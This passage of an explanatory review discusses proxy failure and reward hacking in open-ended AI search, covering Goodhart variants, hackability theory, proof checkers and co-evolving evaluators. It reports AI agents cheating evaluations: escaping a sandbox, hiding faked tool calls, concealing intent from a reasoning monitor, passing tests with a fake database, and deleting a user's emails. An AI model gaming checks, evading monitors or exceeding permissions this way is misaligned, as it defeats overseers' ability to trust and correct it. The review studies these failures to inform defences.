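
On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, ELITE raised the score from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. The DGM reached 86.7 per cent but took 8.8 times as long as ELITE, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3 per cent but took 3.2 times as long. When the researchers removed the fixed checks, ELITE's performance collapsed. An agent in ELITE gains nothing by exploiting a task score, because the search does not use one. But the language model that combines the changes now judges them, and it could keep a harmful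 change that looks useful and passes the checks.

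## Why fixed filters weaken, and when they hold

Most of the criteria in these cases were proxies, which stand in for a goal nobody can measure directly. For example, a benchmark score stands in for programming skill, and a classifier's confidence for resemblance to a starfish. Several theoretical papers explain why selecting on a proxy makes it less reliable. Most assume a search for one best answer, so their results apply only partly to a search that collects many.

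### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cannot observe the true goal, G, and so keeps every option whose proxy score, M, reaches a threshold. It names four ways this selection can break the link between M and G. It also mentions evolution as an important special case, because the options selected in one generation determine which options are likely in the next.

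The simplest failure comes from chance. If M equals G plus a random error, a high score usually reflects both a good candidate and a lucky error. Suppose G and the error are normally distributed around zero with the same spread. A candidate that scores 4 then has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. High scores overstate true value, as they did for the lucky gaits in MAP-Elites, but the highest scorer still has the highest expected true value.

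This may not hold if the errors are distributed differently. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large true values, M and G can correlate negatively among the top scorers. Vesper's packing runs had errors this large, and the exploits ranked above every good packing.

A proxy may also be accurate for ordinary candidates and wrong for extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that underestimates wind speeds above its design limit. The physicists' energy model failed in this way when the search put all the carbon atoms at one point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between chance and extreme-value failures to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The relationship between proxy and value can change sharply outside the familiar range, so tests on ordinary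 candidates give little warning. An optimiser leaves that range by pursuing high scores, but novelty search can leave it even when scores stay low.

Causal confusion occurs when a proxy tracks something that accompanies the goal but does not produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model trained to judge written answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so the model may learn to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. Krcah's first measure had a similar problem, because a taller body had a higher centre of gravity even if it didn't jump.

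The fourth kind, deliberate gaming, involves another agent with goals of its own. According to the 2022 paper, its experiments probably did not capture this because the models were too weak, and its results might not hold once models could do it. Some models can now game measures deliberately. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox and compromised outside systems to try to cheat the evaluation.

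The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad, and that chance errors do not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. Some cases are also hard to classify. Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that revealed faked tool calls, which is causal confusion if the agent was only tidying the log and deliberate gaming if it was trying to raise its score. Ofria's organisms had no goals, but evolution produced much the same effect as gaming. Engineers may find it more useful to separate chance errors, which repeating the same test exposes, from the other three kinds, which it usually does not.

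### Measures that leave out something of value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a proxy omits some of the things people value. In its example, a system that recommends online content affects four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four attributes' levels. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of those levels can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

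The table follows one possible path, with invented starting values and the sum of revenue and engagement as the proxy.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, the proxy works. Cutting diversity from 7 to 5 frees 24 units of the budget (49 − 25), enough to raise revenue from 1 to 5. Freeing another 24 units then requires cutting diversity from 5 to 1, which raises revenue only from 5 to 7. The proxy rises throughout, but the true value peaks midway and ends below where it started.

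The loss stops there because cutting an attribute below zero would free no resources in this example. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general model, lowering an attribute always frees resources. Suppose only revenue (A) and well-being (D) matter, both start at 0, and e^A + e^D cannot exceed 2. Lowering D to −1 lets A rise to 0.49, and lowering it to −10 lets A rise to 0.69. An optimiser that counts only A will accept the second trade, although A + D falls to about −9.3.

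Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any fixed proxy with an omission eventually causes losses as large as one cares to name, under these assumptions:

- The attributes compete for limited resources.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, typically because each attribute brings smaller benefits or higher costs as it grows.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious harm.
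- The optimiser pushes the proxy to its highest possible value, or raises it without limit.

The result does not depend on the optimising algorithm, but it does depend on the last assumption, which many searches do not meet. Novelty search does not optimise a quality score, and a minimal criterion gives no reward for passing by a wide margin. The theorem therefore neither predicts a loss for these searches nor rules one out.

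MAP-Elites is closer to the theorem's setting because it keeps raising the score within each cell, but its grid can still protect an omitted attribute by using it as an axis. If the grid recorded diversity and well-being, the cell where both equal 5 would keep its highest-scoring system, which has the highest true value of all. Similarly, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in the proxy is a gain in true value if the optimiser holds every omitted attribute constant and the proxy values the rest correctly.

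Attributes missing from both the score and the descriptor have no such protection. If a six-legged robot could always walk faster by straining its motors, and neither measure recorded strain, all 13,000 gaits in the map could end up straining the motors, and variety along the recorded axes would not reveal it.

Stopping early could avoid the loss, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among researchers who discuss limiting optimisation for this reason. In the table, the right time to stop is midway, but the designers couldn't tell this from the proxy. They would have to measure diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that updating the proxy regularly can help.

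### Proxies that nobody can hack

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe no matter how hard a program optimises it. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can get a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 point for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth 2 points to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

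Ignoring fine differences can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the numbers. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that counts each room as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone, although together they are worth 2.5.

Even the safe proxies fail if the robot can act at random. Take the proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom, and compare two policies:

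| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic and nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen always | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy now favours the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set includes every stochastic policy, a proxy is safe from this, or unhackable, only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help, since slight changes in a policy's probabilities can still reverse the order.

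The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, some proxy always distinguishes some of the policies, ignores or adds some differences, and never reverses the true order. Any archive is finite, so such a proxy exists for it. But the proof does not show how to find that proxy without knowing the true reward. The relevant set also includes every candidate the search has yet to generate, and one new candidate can make a safe proxy hackable.

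MAP-Elites has an advantage here because it compares a candidate only with the occupant of its own cell. The score therefore needs to preserve the true order only within each cell, which is a weaker requirement than Skalse and colleagues impose. In the worked example, the score failed even this requirement because it ranked a toppling robot above a walking robot in the same cell.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. A single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would find that pair. The definition also counts behaviours that score low on the proxy but are actually very good, which are much less worrying. Skalse and colleagues also emphasise that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. In an experiment they cite, Pan and colleagues built imperfect proxies for nine settings, and optimisation led to reward hacking in five.

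*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary reference policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to an engineer's question of whether optimising the proxy will make things worse than before.

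### Does a safety judgement cover later outputs?

These results concern a fixed set of options, but an open-ended search keeps adding to the set. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed the definition that Sheth and colleagues use, which requires outputs to be both novel and learnable for a given observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs. The two conditions are:

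- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is an output T′ after T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** for any t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

For example, suppose an observer stops learning after 10 outputs and predicts output 20 with an error of 3. Novelty requires some later output on which this observer's error exceeds 3. Learnability requires an observer who has seen 15 outputs to predict output 20 with an error below 3.

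Whether a system is open-ended therefore depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a program that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs unpredictable but learn nothing from them, while an engineering student would find them novel and could learn from them. A system can also stop being open-ended. The novelty of AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, began to level off after about a month of training.

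The definition itself contains a fixed criterion. The observer's measure of error determines which features count as interesting, and Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose it before knowing anything about the system. This stops the observer from changing the standard to fit the results. Otherwise, an observer could discard the system's outputs, invent better ones and call the system open-ended.

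Sheth and colleagues base a safety argument on this definition. An observer at time t estimates the expected harm of an output and accepts it if the estimate is below a threshold ε. Certification fails if one output falls below the threshold and a later one exceeds it. Sheth and colleagues argue that tests on early outputs may not represent the risks of later ones, because a novel system keeps producing outputs unlike those the observer has studied.

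This is a good argument against testing a system once and trusting it indefinitely, but it does not show that a later output will be harmful. A program that composed increasingly strange melodies could meet both conditions without the melodies becoming more dangerous. Sheth and colleagues accept a similar limit when they apply the argument to human values, because novelty and learnability do not determine whether an output agrees with those values.

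Their formula also leaves out the harder case, in which a filter rates a dangerous output as safe. It uses the observer's state at time t for both estimates, so it describes only a later output that the same observer would rate as too risky. A fixed filter that checked every output could reject that one. Novelty makes a filter that learned from examples more likely to mistake a dangerous output for a safe one, as the evolved images showed, but a filter can still judge some outputs correctly even if nobody could have predicted them.

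Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. They do not derive this from the definition, but support it with the example of OpenClaw, a system of AI agents. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days of launch, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the system. This shows that growth can outpace safety work, but does not establish that it must do so.

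The robot experiments give mixed evidence. In the open circle, screening made the six-legged robot far safer and slightly improved its archive. Among the columns, the researchers gave up some novelty for safety. So the conflict exists in some settings, but a system that starts out poorly designed may be able to improve on all three.

### Search without an objective

Kenneth Stanley thinks the language of optimisation misdescribes open-ended processes. In a 2024 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he argued that an objective is something a process has not yet achieved. The first cell already survived and reproduced, so he regards survival as a constraint on all later organisms rather than evolution's objective. He accepts that optimisation explains small adaptations, but says it cannot account for the diversity of life, which owes much to organisms escaping competition by finding new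 niches.

Stanley expects a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to be open-ended as well. He thinks it would have many interests, so taking extreme measures for one would harm the others too much. He does not claim this would make it safe, and he considers open-endedness a different kind of danger, which people overlook if they think only about optimisers.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) supports part of this view. It presents novelty search as a form of adaptation that accepts good-enough solutions. But it also describes both evolution and QD algorithms as combining a drive for quality with a drive for diversity. Stanley's distinction therefore applies best to pure novelty search, and much less to systems such as AlphaEvolve that keep raising a score.

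Shapira replied that mutations that help an organism survive accumulate much as an optimiser improves a score. He also thinks people need stepping stones because their foresight is limited, and that a superintelligence in the early 1800s could have designed modern electronic computers without first developing vacuum tubes. Stanley answered that even a superintelligence would have to experiment, because nobody can foresee which technologies will lead to which. Neither could test his claim about superintelligence directly.

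Ofria's experiment is more directly relevant to the dispute about fixed filters. His organisms had no target. They only had to reproduce and pass a test, both of which are constraints in Stanley's sense. They still evolved to evade the test, because those that did left more offspring. Removing the objective therefore does not remove the selection pressure to evade a filter.

A search can also produce something harmful without maximising anything. If each new output independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful output would be 63 per cent after 100,000 outputs and over 99 per cent after 500,000.

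Ecoffet and colleagues also contrast open-ended search with the usual worry about AI, that a powerful optimiser will pursue a flawed objective such as making as many paperclips as possible. They suggest that open-ended search may be fundamentally in tension with safety work that specifies objectives from the top down. Rohin Shah, reviewing their paper in *Alignment Newsletter #115*, expected open-ended search to need very similar safety work to AI trained by reinforcement learning. He thought the problems would differ in difficulty but not in kind. The cases so far mostly support him, since the same kinds of proxy failure occur in evolved robots, image generators and coding agents.

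### When a fixed filter holds

A fixed filter can withstand any amount of search under three conditions:

1. The designer has fully specified the property that matters.
2. The check is sound, meaning that it never accepts a candidate without that property.
3. The search cannot alter the check or falsify what it reads.

A formal proof checker comes close to meeting all three. The user writes a theorem in a precise language, and the search supplies a proof as a series of steps. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the permitted axioms and rules. The kernel can check a proof that nobody expected, or one too long for any person to follow, because it applies the same rules to every step.

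Soundness matters more the longer the search runs, because a judge with even a small error rate lets through more bad candidates over time, while a sound checker accepts none. A sound checker may reject a correct argument that is badly written, but then the search loses only a useful result.

Krentsel and colleagues, who study software written by AI agents, distinguish three gaps through which a bad program can pass:

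| Gap | What goes wrong | Does a sound proof close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation gap | The evaluator accepts a program that breaks the stated requirements | Yes, if the kernel and the other code it relies on are correct |
| Requirement gap | The stated requirements differ from what people want | No |
| Model gap | The assumed conditions differ from those in the real world | No |

A theorem about whole numbers does not depend on a model of the physical world, so in pure mathematics the main remaining risk is the requirement gap: the user may write a different theorem from the one intended. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If a user set up a search for a counterexample but forgot the word "positive", the search could return the exploit 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the checker would correctly accept it.

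Contradictory assumptions are worse, because every statement follows from a contradiction. A search could then prove the theorem, or its opposite, in a few lines. Searches tend to find such mistakes because the flawed statement is often much easier to prove. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof and doesn't change during the search, so mathematicians can review it once, carefully.

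The third condition covers the evaluator's inputs as well as its code. A search that could edit the theorem or add axioms could make the proof trivial, so the user has to fix both. Protecting only the code is not enough, as AlphaEvolve's redefined list and agent 114's missing markers showed. A proof checker avoids this problem because it checks each step itself instead of relying on the candidate's report that the proof is valid.

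A rule stored where an agent can lose or rewrite it is even weaker. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent whose user had told it to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed earlier text and dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. In another case, an agent added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in its behaviour for two weeks.

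Outside mathematics, engineers have proved important properties of real software, including the seL4 operating system kernel, but stating everything people want from a program is much harder. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that made a database six times faster, and the result passed every correctness test. The test data were predictable, so the agent's program regenerated the values on demand instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that a database must store what its users give it, so even a formal proof that the program met the stated requirements would not have exposed the problem.

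Sound filters are therefore most practical for narrow properties. An engineer could require a proof that each generated program never writes outside its own memory, and the filter would be as reliable for the millionth program as for the first. The filter would not show that the programs were useful or harmless in other respects.

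## Filters that change with the search

When nobody can specify in advance what matters, a designer can let the criterion change during the search, either by asking people to judge the results or by improving an automatic evaluator.

### People choosing among novel candidates

Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, put people inside novelty search. They reused the robot and the two closed mazes from the 2008 experiment. The user sees 12 robot paths drawn on the maze, picks the promising ones and chooses one of three operations:

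- **Step** breeds a single new generation from the chosen robots.
- **Novelty** runs novelty search from them until it has found at least 12 behaviours that are new to the whole session.
- **Optimize** runs a goal-directed search from them.

Six people who already knew evolutionary algorithms each solved both mazes five times. Five others worked without the Novelty operation. Because users could see the way through the maze, Woolley and Stanley also ran an automatic search that rewarded robots for following the correct route. The table gives the average number of robots tested before one reached the goal.

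| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| People with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| People without novelty search | 12,741 | 24,447 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Reward for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Reward for nearness to the goal | 55,066 | 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

The search that rewarded following the route did about as well as novelty search alone, so knowing the route does not explain the advantage. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people also notice subtler signs, such as needless loops in a robot's path, that would be hard to put into a formula.

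Each solution took about 30 choices and five to seven minutes, including computing time. Without the Novelty operation, users needed about 1,180 operations on the hard maze. Thirty choices is manageable for a maze, but larger searches would need many more. On the hard maze, users made one choice for every 234 robots tested, and each choice took about 13 seconds. At that rate, the 40 million trials behind the six-legged robot's map would take about 170,000 choices and 600 hours.

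In an earlier version of the study, *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2012) answer the objection that a machine should do without human help. They note that somebody has to write the fitness function anyway, and they think that person's time may be better spent making choices for a few minutes.

The experiment provides little evidence about exploits. Woolley and Stanley mention that novelty search gets lost in large spaces, but they did not test people on the maze with two walls removed, where robots wandered off into empty space. A user would probably have ignored those robots, because the screen shows where they went.

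### Learning what counts as different

People can also teach the program a measure instead of making every choice themselves. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), people judge how similar solutions are, and the program gradually learns a measure of difference from their answers. This measure replaces the hand-written behaviour descriptor.

On standard robotics and reinforcement learning benchmarks, the method did about as well as QD with hand-written descriptors and significantly better than methods that find a descriptor without human help. It also made an image generator's output more varied, and people in user studies preferred the results.

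The method saves attention only if the program can generalise from a small sample of judgements, because an archive of 1,000 solutions contains 499,500 possible pairs, far too many for people to compare. The measure may be wrong about solutions unlike those in the sample, which is a reason to keep collecting judgements as the search continues.

A better descriptor would help with some of the earlier failures. Foot contact gives the same description to a robot walking on its elbows and one that keeps its legs still, but people would probably not confuse the two. However, the method changes only what counts as different. If the quality score rewards toppling over, a learned descriptor may only sort the toppling robots into more kinds.

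### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let automatic evaluators evolve alongside the agents they judge. The name refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

Each entry in the archive is a workspace of code. It contains an agent that does the task, such as a programmer, and an evaluator, such as a code reviewer. A third agent edits all of this code, including its own. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents cannot edit the code that runs the search and keeps the scores. The search works as follows:

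1. The system freezes one evaluator, which judges the agents' work for a period called an epoch.
2. During the epoch, the search produces new workspaces, whose evaluators become challengers.
3. The system tests the challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewers, the anchor consists of research papers and the decisions to accept or reject them.
4. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger takes over if it beats the current evaluator on the anchor.
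5. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and keeps the rest.

To avoid promoting an evaluator that was merely lucky, the system compares cautious estimates of accuracy. Each estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a success rate. An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples gets an estimate of 0.53, while one that is right on 70 of 100 gets 0.62. The second ranks higher despite its lower success rate because it was tested on more examples.

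If the system tested every evaluator on the whole anchor, each replacement would have to raise the anchor score, so an anchor of 100 equally weighted examples would allow at most 100 replacements. If estimates are off by up to η, a new evaluator can be worse than the old one by up to 2η. For example, estimates that are off by up to 3 percentage points could let the standard fall by 6 points in one replacement.

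In some runs, Iacob and colleagues added a second test, which rewarded later evaluators for rejecting AI-written papers or code that the old, replaced evaluator had accepted. This targets the old evaluator's mistakes, but it also penalises a new evaluator for accepting work that the old one had rightly accepted. Retraining AlexNet on fooling images similarly led the network to reject many recognisable pictures.

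### What the changing evaluators achieved

The main baseline combines the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search with Hyperagents' editable workspaces and keeps the evaluator fixed. DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, and Polyglot is the set of programming exercises used to test the Darwin Gödel Machine. The table compares the best agents from each search on tasks that were not used in that search.

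| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Changing evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot | Tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Writing research papers | Average acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Writing mathematical proofs | Average grade out of 7 from three AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The programming gains are small. The difference is 23 solved tasks against 21 on the 28 held-out DeepSWE tasks, and 119 against 116 on Polyglot. Both searches also used the benchmarks' ordinary tests, so the changing reviewer supplemented a fixed measure.

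The gain in paper writing is much larger and hardly depends on extra computing. The search with the changing evaluator used nearly the same amount of computing as the baseline and produced a writer whose papers were accepted 38.8 per cent of the time. One of the four reviewers came from the same search as the writer, but without that reviewer the best writer's acceptance rate is still about 44 per cent, against 26 for the baseline. However, no person read the papers. The four reviewers accepted between 5 and 86 per cent of the same writer's papers, so the average depends more on which reviewers were on the panel than on whether the papers were good.

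In proof writing, the searches with fixed and changing evaluators did equally well at the closest comparable cost, and the changing evaluator did better only in a longer search. One of the three graders had evolved alongside the winning prover. Without that grader's scores, the prover averaged 4.03, compared with 3.60 for the fixed-evaluator prover and 4.08 for a hand-designed system.

### Whether exploits became rarer

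Iacob and colleagues did not count exploits. The nearest evidence comes from a run in which they never replaced the paper reviewer. By the end, this reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although half of the human papers in its anchor had been rejected. The writer had apparently learned to satisfy that one reviewer. Replacing the reviewer raised accuracy on the anchor from 78 per cent to between 91 and 95. But the new reviewers still accepted about 90 per cent of the writer's papers, and nobody established how many of those papers deserved acceptance.

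The DeepSWE results are clearer, because tests show which of the coder's patches worked. The system replaced its code reviewer 11 times. Six of the reviewers it promoted accepted between 82 and 100 per cent of the failing patches. The last reviewer accepted only 21 per cent of the failing patches, but also only 35 per cent of the passing ones. Its filtering raised the share of passing patches from 75 per cent of the 1,181 it judged to about 83 per cent of those it accepted.

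The best coder appeared after only three replacements, well before this last reviewer, so stricter review during the search probably contributed little to the improvement in coding. Another possible cause is that the coder and reviewer share code, so an edit that helped one often helped the other. In that run, 83 per cent of accepted code edits changed shared code or both roles.

These figures also measure ordinary errors better than exploits. A patch that cheated the tests would count as passing, and a reviewer that correctly rejected it would appear to have made a mistake.

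Changing the criterion did correct one bias, in favour of AI-written papers. The most accurate reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted them 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human papers. The reviewer that had learned to reject papers its predecessor had accepted took roughly 30 per cent of each. It judged 80 per cent of human papers correctly, compared with 88 per cent for the biased reviewer. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which the experiment did not test.

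### When the judge and the search adapt to each other

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the broader case for updating evaluators. An evaluator learns from a certain range of outputs, and it becomes less reliable as training moves the outputs of the model it judges outside that range. Training the evaluator on fresh examples can correct this, and some methods specifically use outputs that fooled it.

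Updating a learned judge does not always help. Wang and colleagues cite work by Wolf and others in which it reduced exploits only when done in certain ways. They also describe URPO, a method in which one model both produces answers and grades them. The model's own grades were often not enough to make it a reliable judge, and it still needed data on human preferences.

The main warning about filters that change with the search is that the evaluator and the model can settle into a "newly obfuscated equilibrium", in which the model still cheats but the evaluator no longer detects it. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Baker and colleagues on coding agents. A second model that read the agents' written reasoning caught cheating more often than a model that saw only their actions. When the researchers made this monitor part of the training reward, the agents learned to leave their intentions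 out of the reasoning and kept cheating.

Something similar happened to Ofria, whose second test led to organisms that performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. In both cases, a drop in detected exploits could mean that there were fewer exploits or that the remaining ones were better hidden. A researcher can tell which only with a check that is not used in selection.

In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the anchor keeps a writer and a reviewer from simply colluding to get bad papers accepted, because a reviewer that does badly on the anchor is replaced. But the anchor protects only against faults that its examples contain. If none of its papers contained made-up data, a reviewer that never checked for it would not be penalised, and writers could learn to make data up. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that even a good anchor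 confines them to the judgements it contains.

### Untested limits on exploration

Sheth and colleagues propose several ways to keep an open-ended search under control, but report no experiments. One is to let the search explore only within a set distance of behaviours already known to be safe. In simple settings, an engineer could define the distance with a formula. For text or software, they suggest a language model could estimate it.

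This should work best where similar behaviours carry similar risks, such as small changes in a robot's walking speed. Software is harder, because changing one character can reverse a permission check. The designer must also decide whether the safe region may grow. If it can't, the search will eventually run out of new behaviours, but if every approved behaviour becomes a new reference point, mistakes accumulate. A judge that wrongly approved 1 in 50 additions would have an 87 per cent chance of admitting at least one unsafe reference point in 100 additions.

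Another proposal is to limit how complex outputs may become, or how much each may differ from the last. This would give reviewers time to keep up, which matters because people caught several exploits by reading code or watching robots. It would not prevent exploits that need only a small change, such as agent 114's new log format. A limit on each change also doesn't limit the total, since 100 changes of 20 lines can add 2,000 lines.

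Tight limits may also remove stepping stones. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with two imaginary societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study and share whatever they like, and may discover new weapons along the way. In the other, a central agency controls research so tightly that scientists make little progress. Ecoffet and colleagues do not settle how to get most of the benefits with little of the risk.

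Sheth and colleagues also suggest overseers that evolve with the system and specialise in safety. Monitors that need little compute would check every output and pass doubtful ones to more capable models or to people. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is the closest test of an evolving overseer, although its evaluators judge quality, not danger. Its code reviewers kept being promoted while still letting most bad work through, because each one only had to beat its predecessor. A safety overseer would also need to meet a minimum standard.

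### What a changing standard costs

When the evaluator changes, old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. A paper writer whose work one reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the time may be worse than one whose work a stricter reviewer accepts 40 per cent of the time. The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore names a best paper writer only within each epoch, and Iacob and colleagues used outside reviewers to compare writers from different epochs. When they kept old scores instead of erasing them, the ranking of agents barely changed after the evaluator was replaced, and the outdated scores eventually stopped further replacements.

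After erasing scores, the system has to repeat some judgements. It limits the number by doubling the interval between checkpoints and rescoring old agents only when the search returns to them. With doubling intervals, rescoring everything at every checkpoint in a run of 12,288 evaluations would take at most about 24,600 extra judgements, whereas it could take 75 million with a checkpoint after every evaluation.

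A fixed filter avoids these drawbacks and is easier to audit, because an engineer who finds a flaw knows that it affected the whole run. With a changing filter, the engineer must first find out which version approved each result. A filter meant to stay fixed can still change if it relies on a company's language model and the company updates that model. No checkpoint would then mark the change, so the system could not identify which scores to erase.

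The search can also influence its evaluator. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the same editing agent rewrites both the worker and the evaluator, and a workspace gets credit for both. Freezing the evaluator prevents an agent from changing it mid-epoch, and the anchor determines which evaluator comes next. Without an anchor, a workspace could gain by making its evaluator more lenient. The search can influence people too, since it determines what they see before they decide what looks interesting.

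### Fixed prohibitions with an adaptive judge

A mixed design would keep a few prohibitions fixed and let a changing judge assess everything else. Sheth and colleagues support rules that a system must never break, but accept that these rules cannot cover every danger. In a search for faster programs, for example, a fixed prohibition could block access to the files that hold the correct answers. The judge could look for new tricks and learn from the ones that people find.

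If the judge can reject a program but cannot waive a prohibition, a manipulated judge can let through only what the prohibitions already allow. Both the prohibitions and the examples used to test new judges need protection from the search. People should also keep adding examples of newly discovered exploits, or the judge will learn to recognise only old ones. Each addition changes the test, so the system would have to retest the current judge before comparing it with new ones.

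The evidence for this combination is indirect. The Red Queen Gödel Machine has a fixed anchor, fixed scoring code and a changing judge. Its anchored evaluators improved, but the anchor tests the judges and does not prohibit any output. ELITE collapsed without its basic functional checks, which suggests that a language model's judgement was not enough on its own. But ELITE's judge did not change during the search, and neither did Vesper's inspector.

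None of these studies compared prohibitions alone, an adaptive judge alone, and the two together. Such a comparison would need people outside the search to inspect a random sample from each archive, including results every filter had approved. They would need to count both the exploits that got through and the valid surprises the filters had rejected, because otherwise a filter that rejected everything would come out best.
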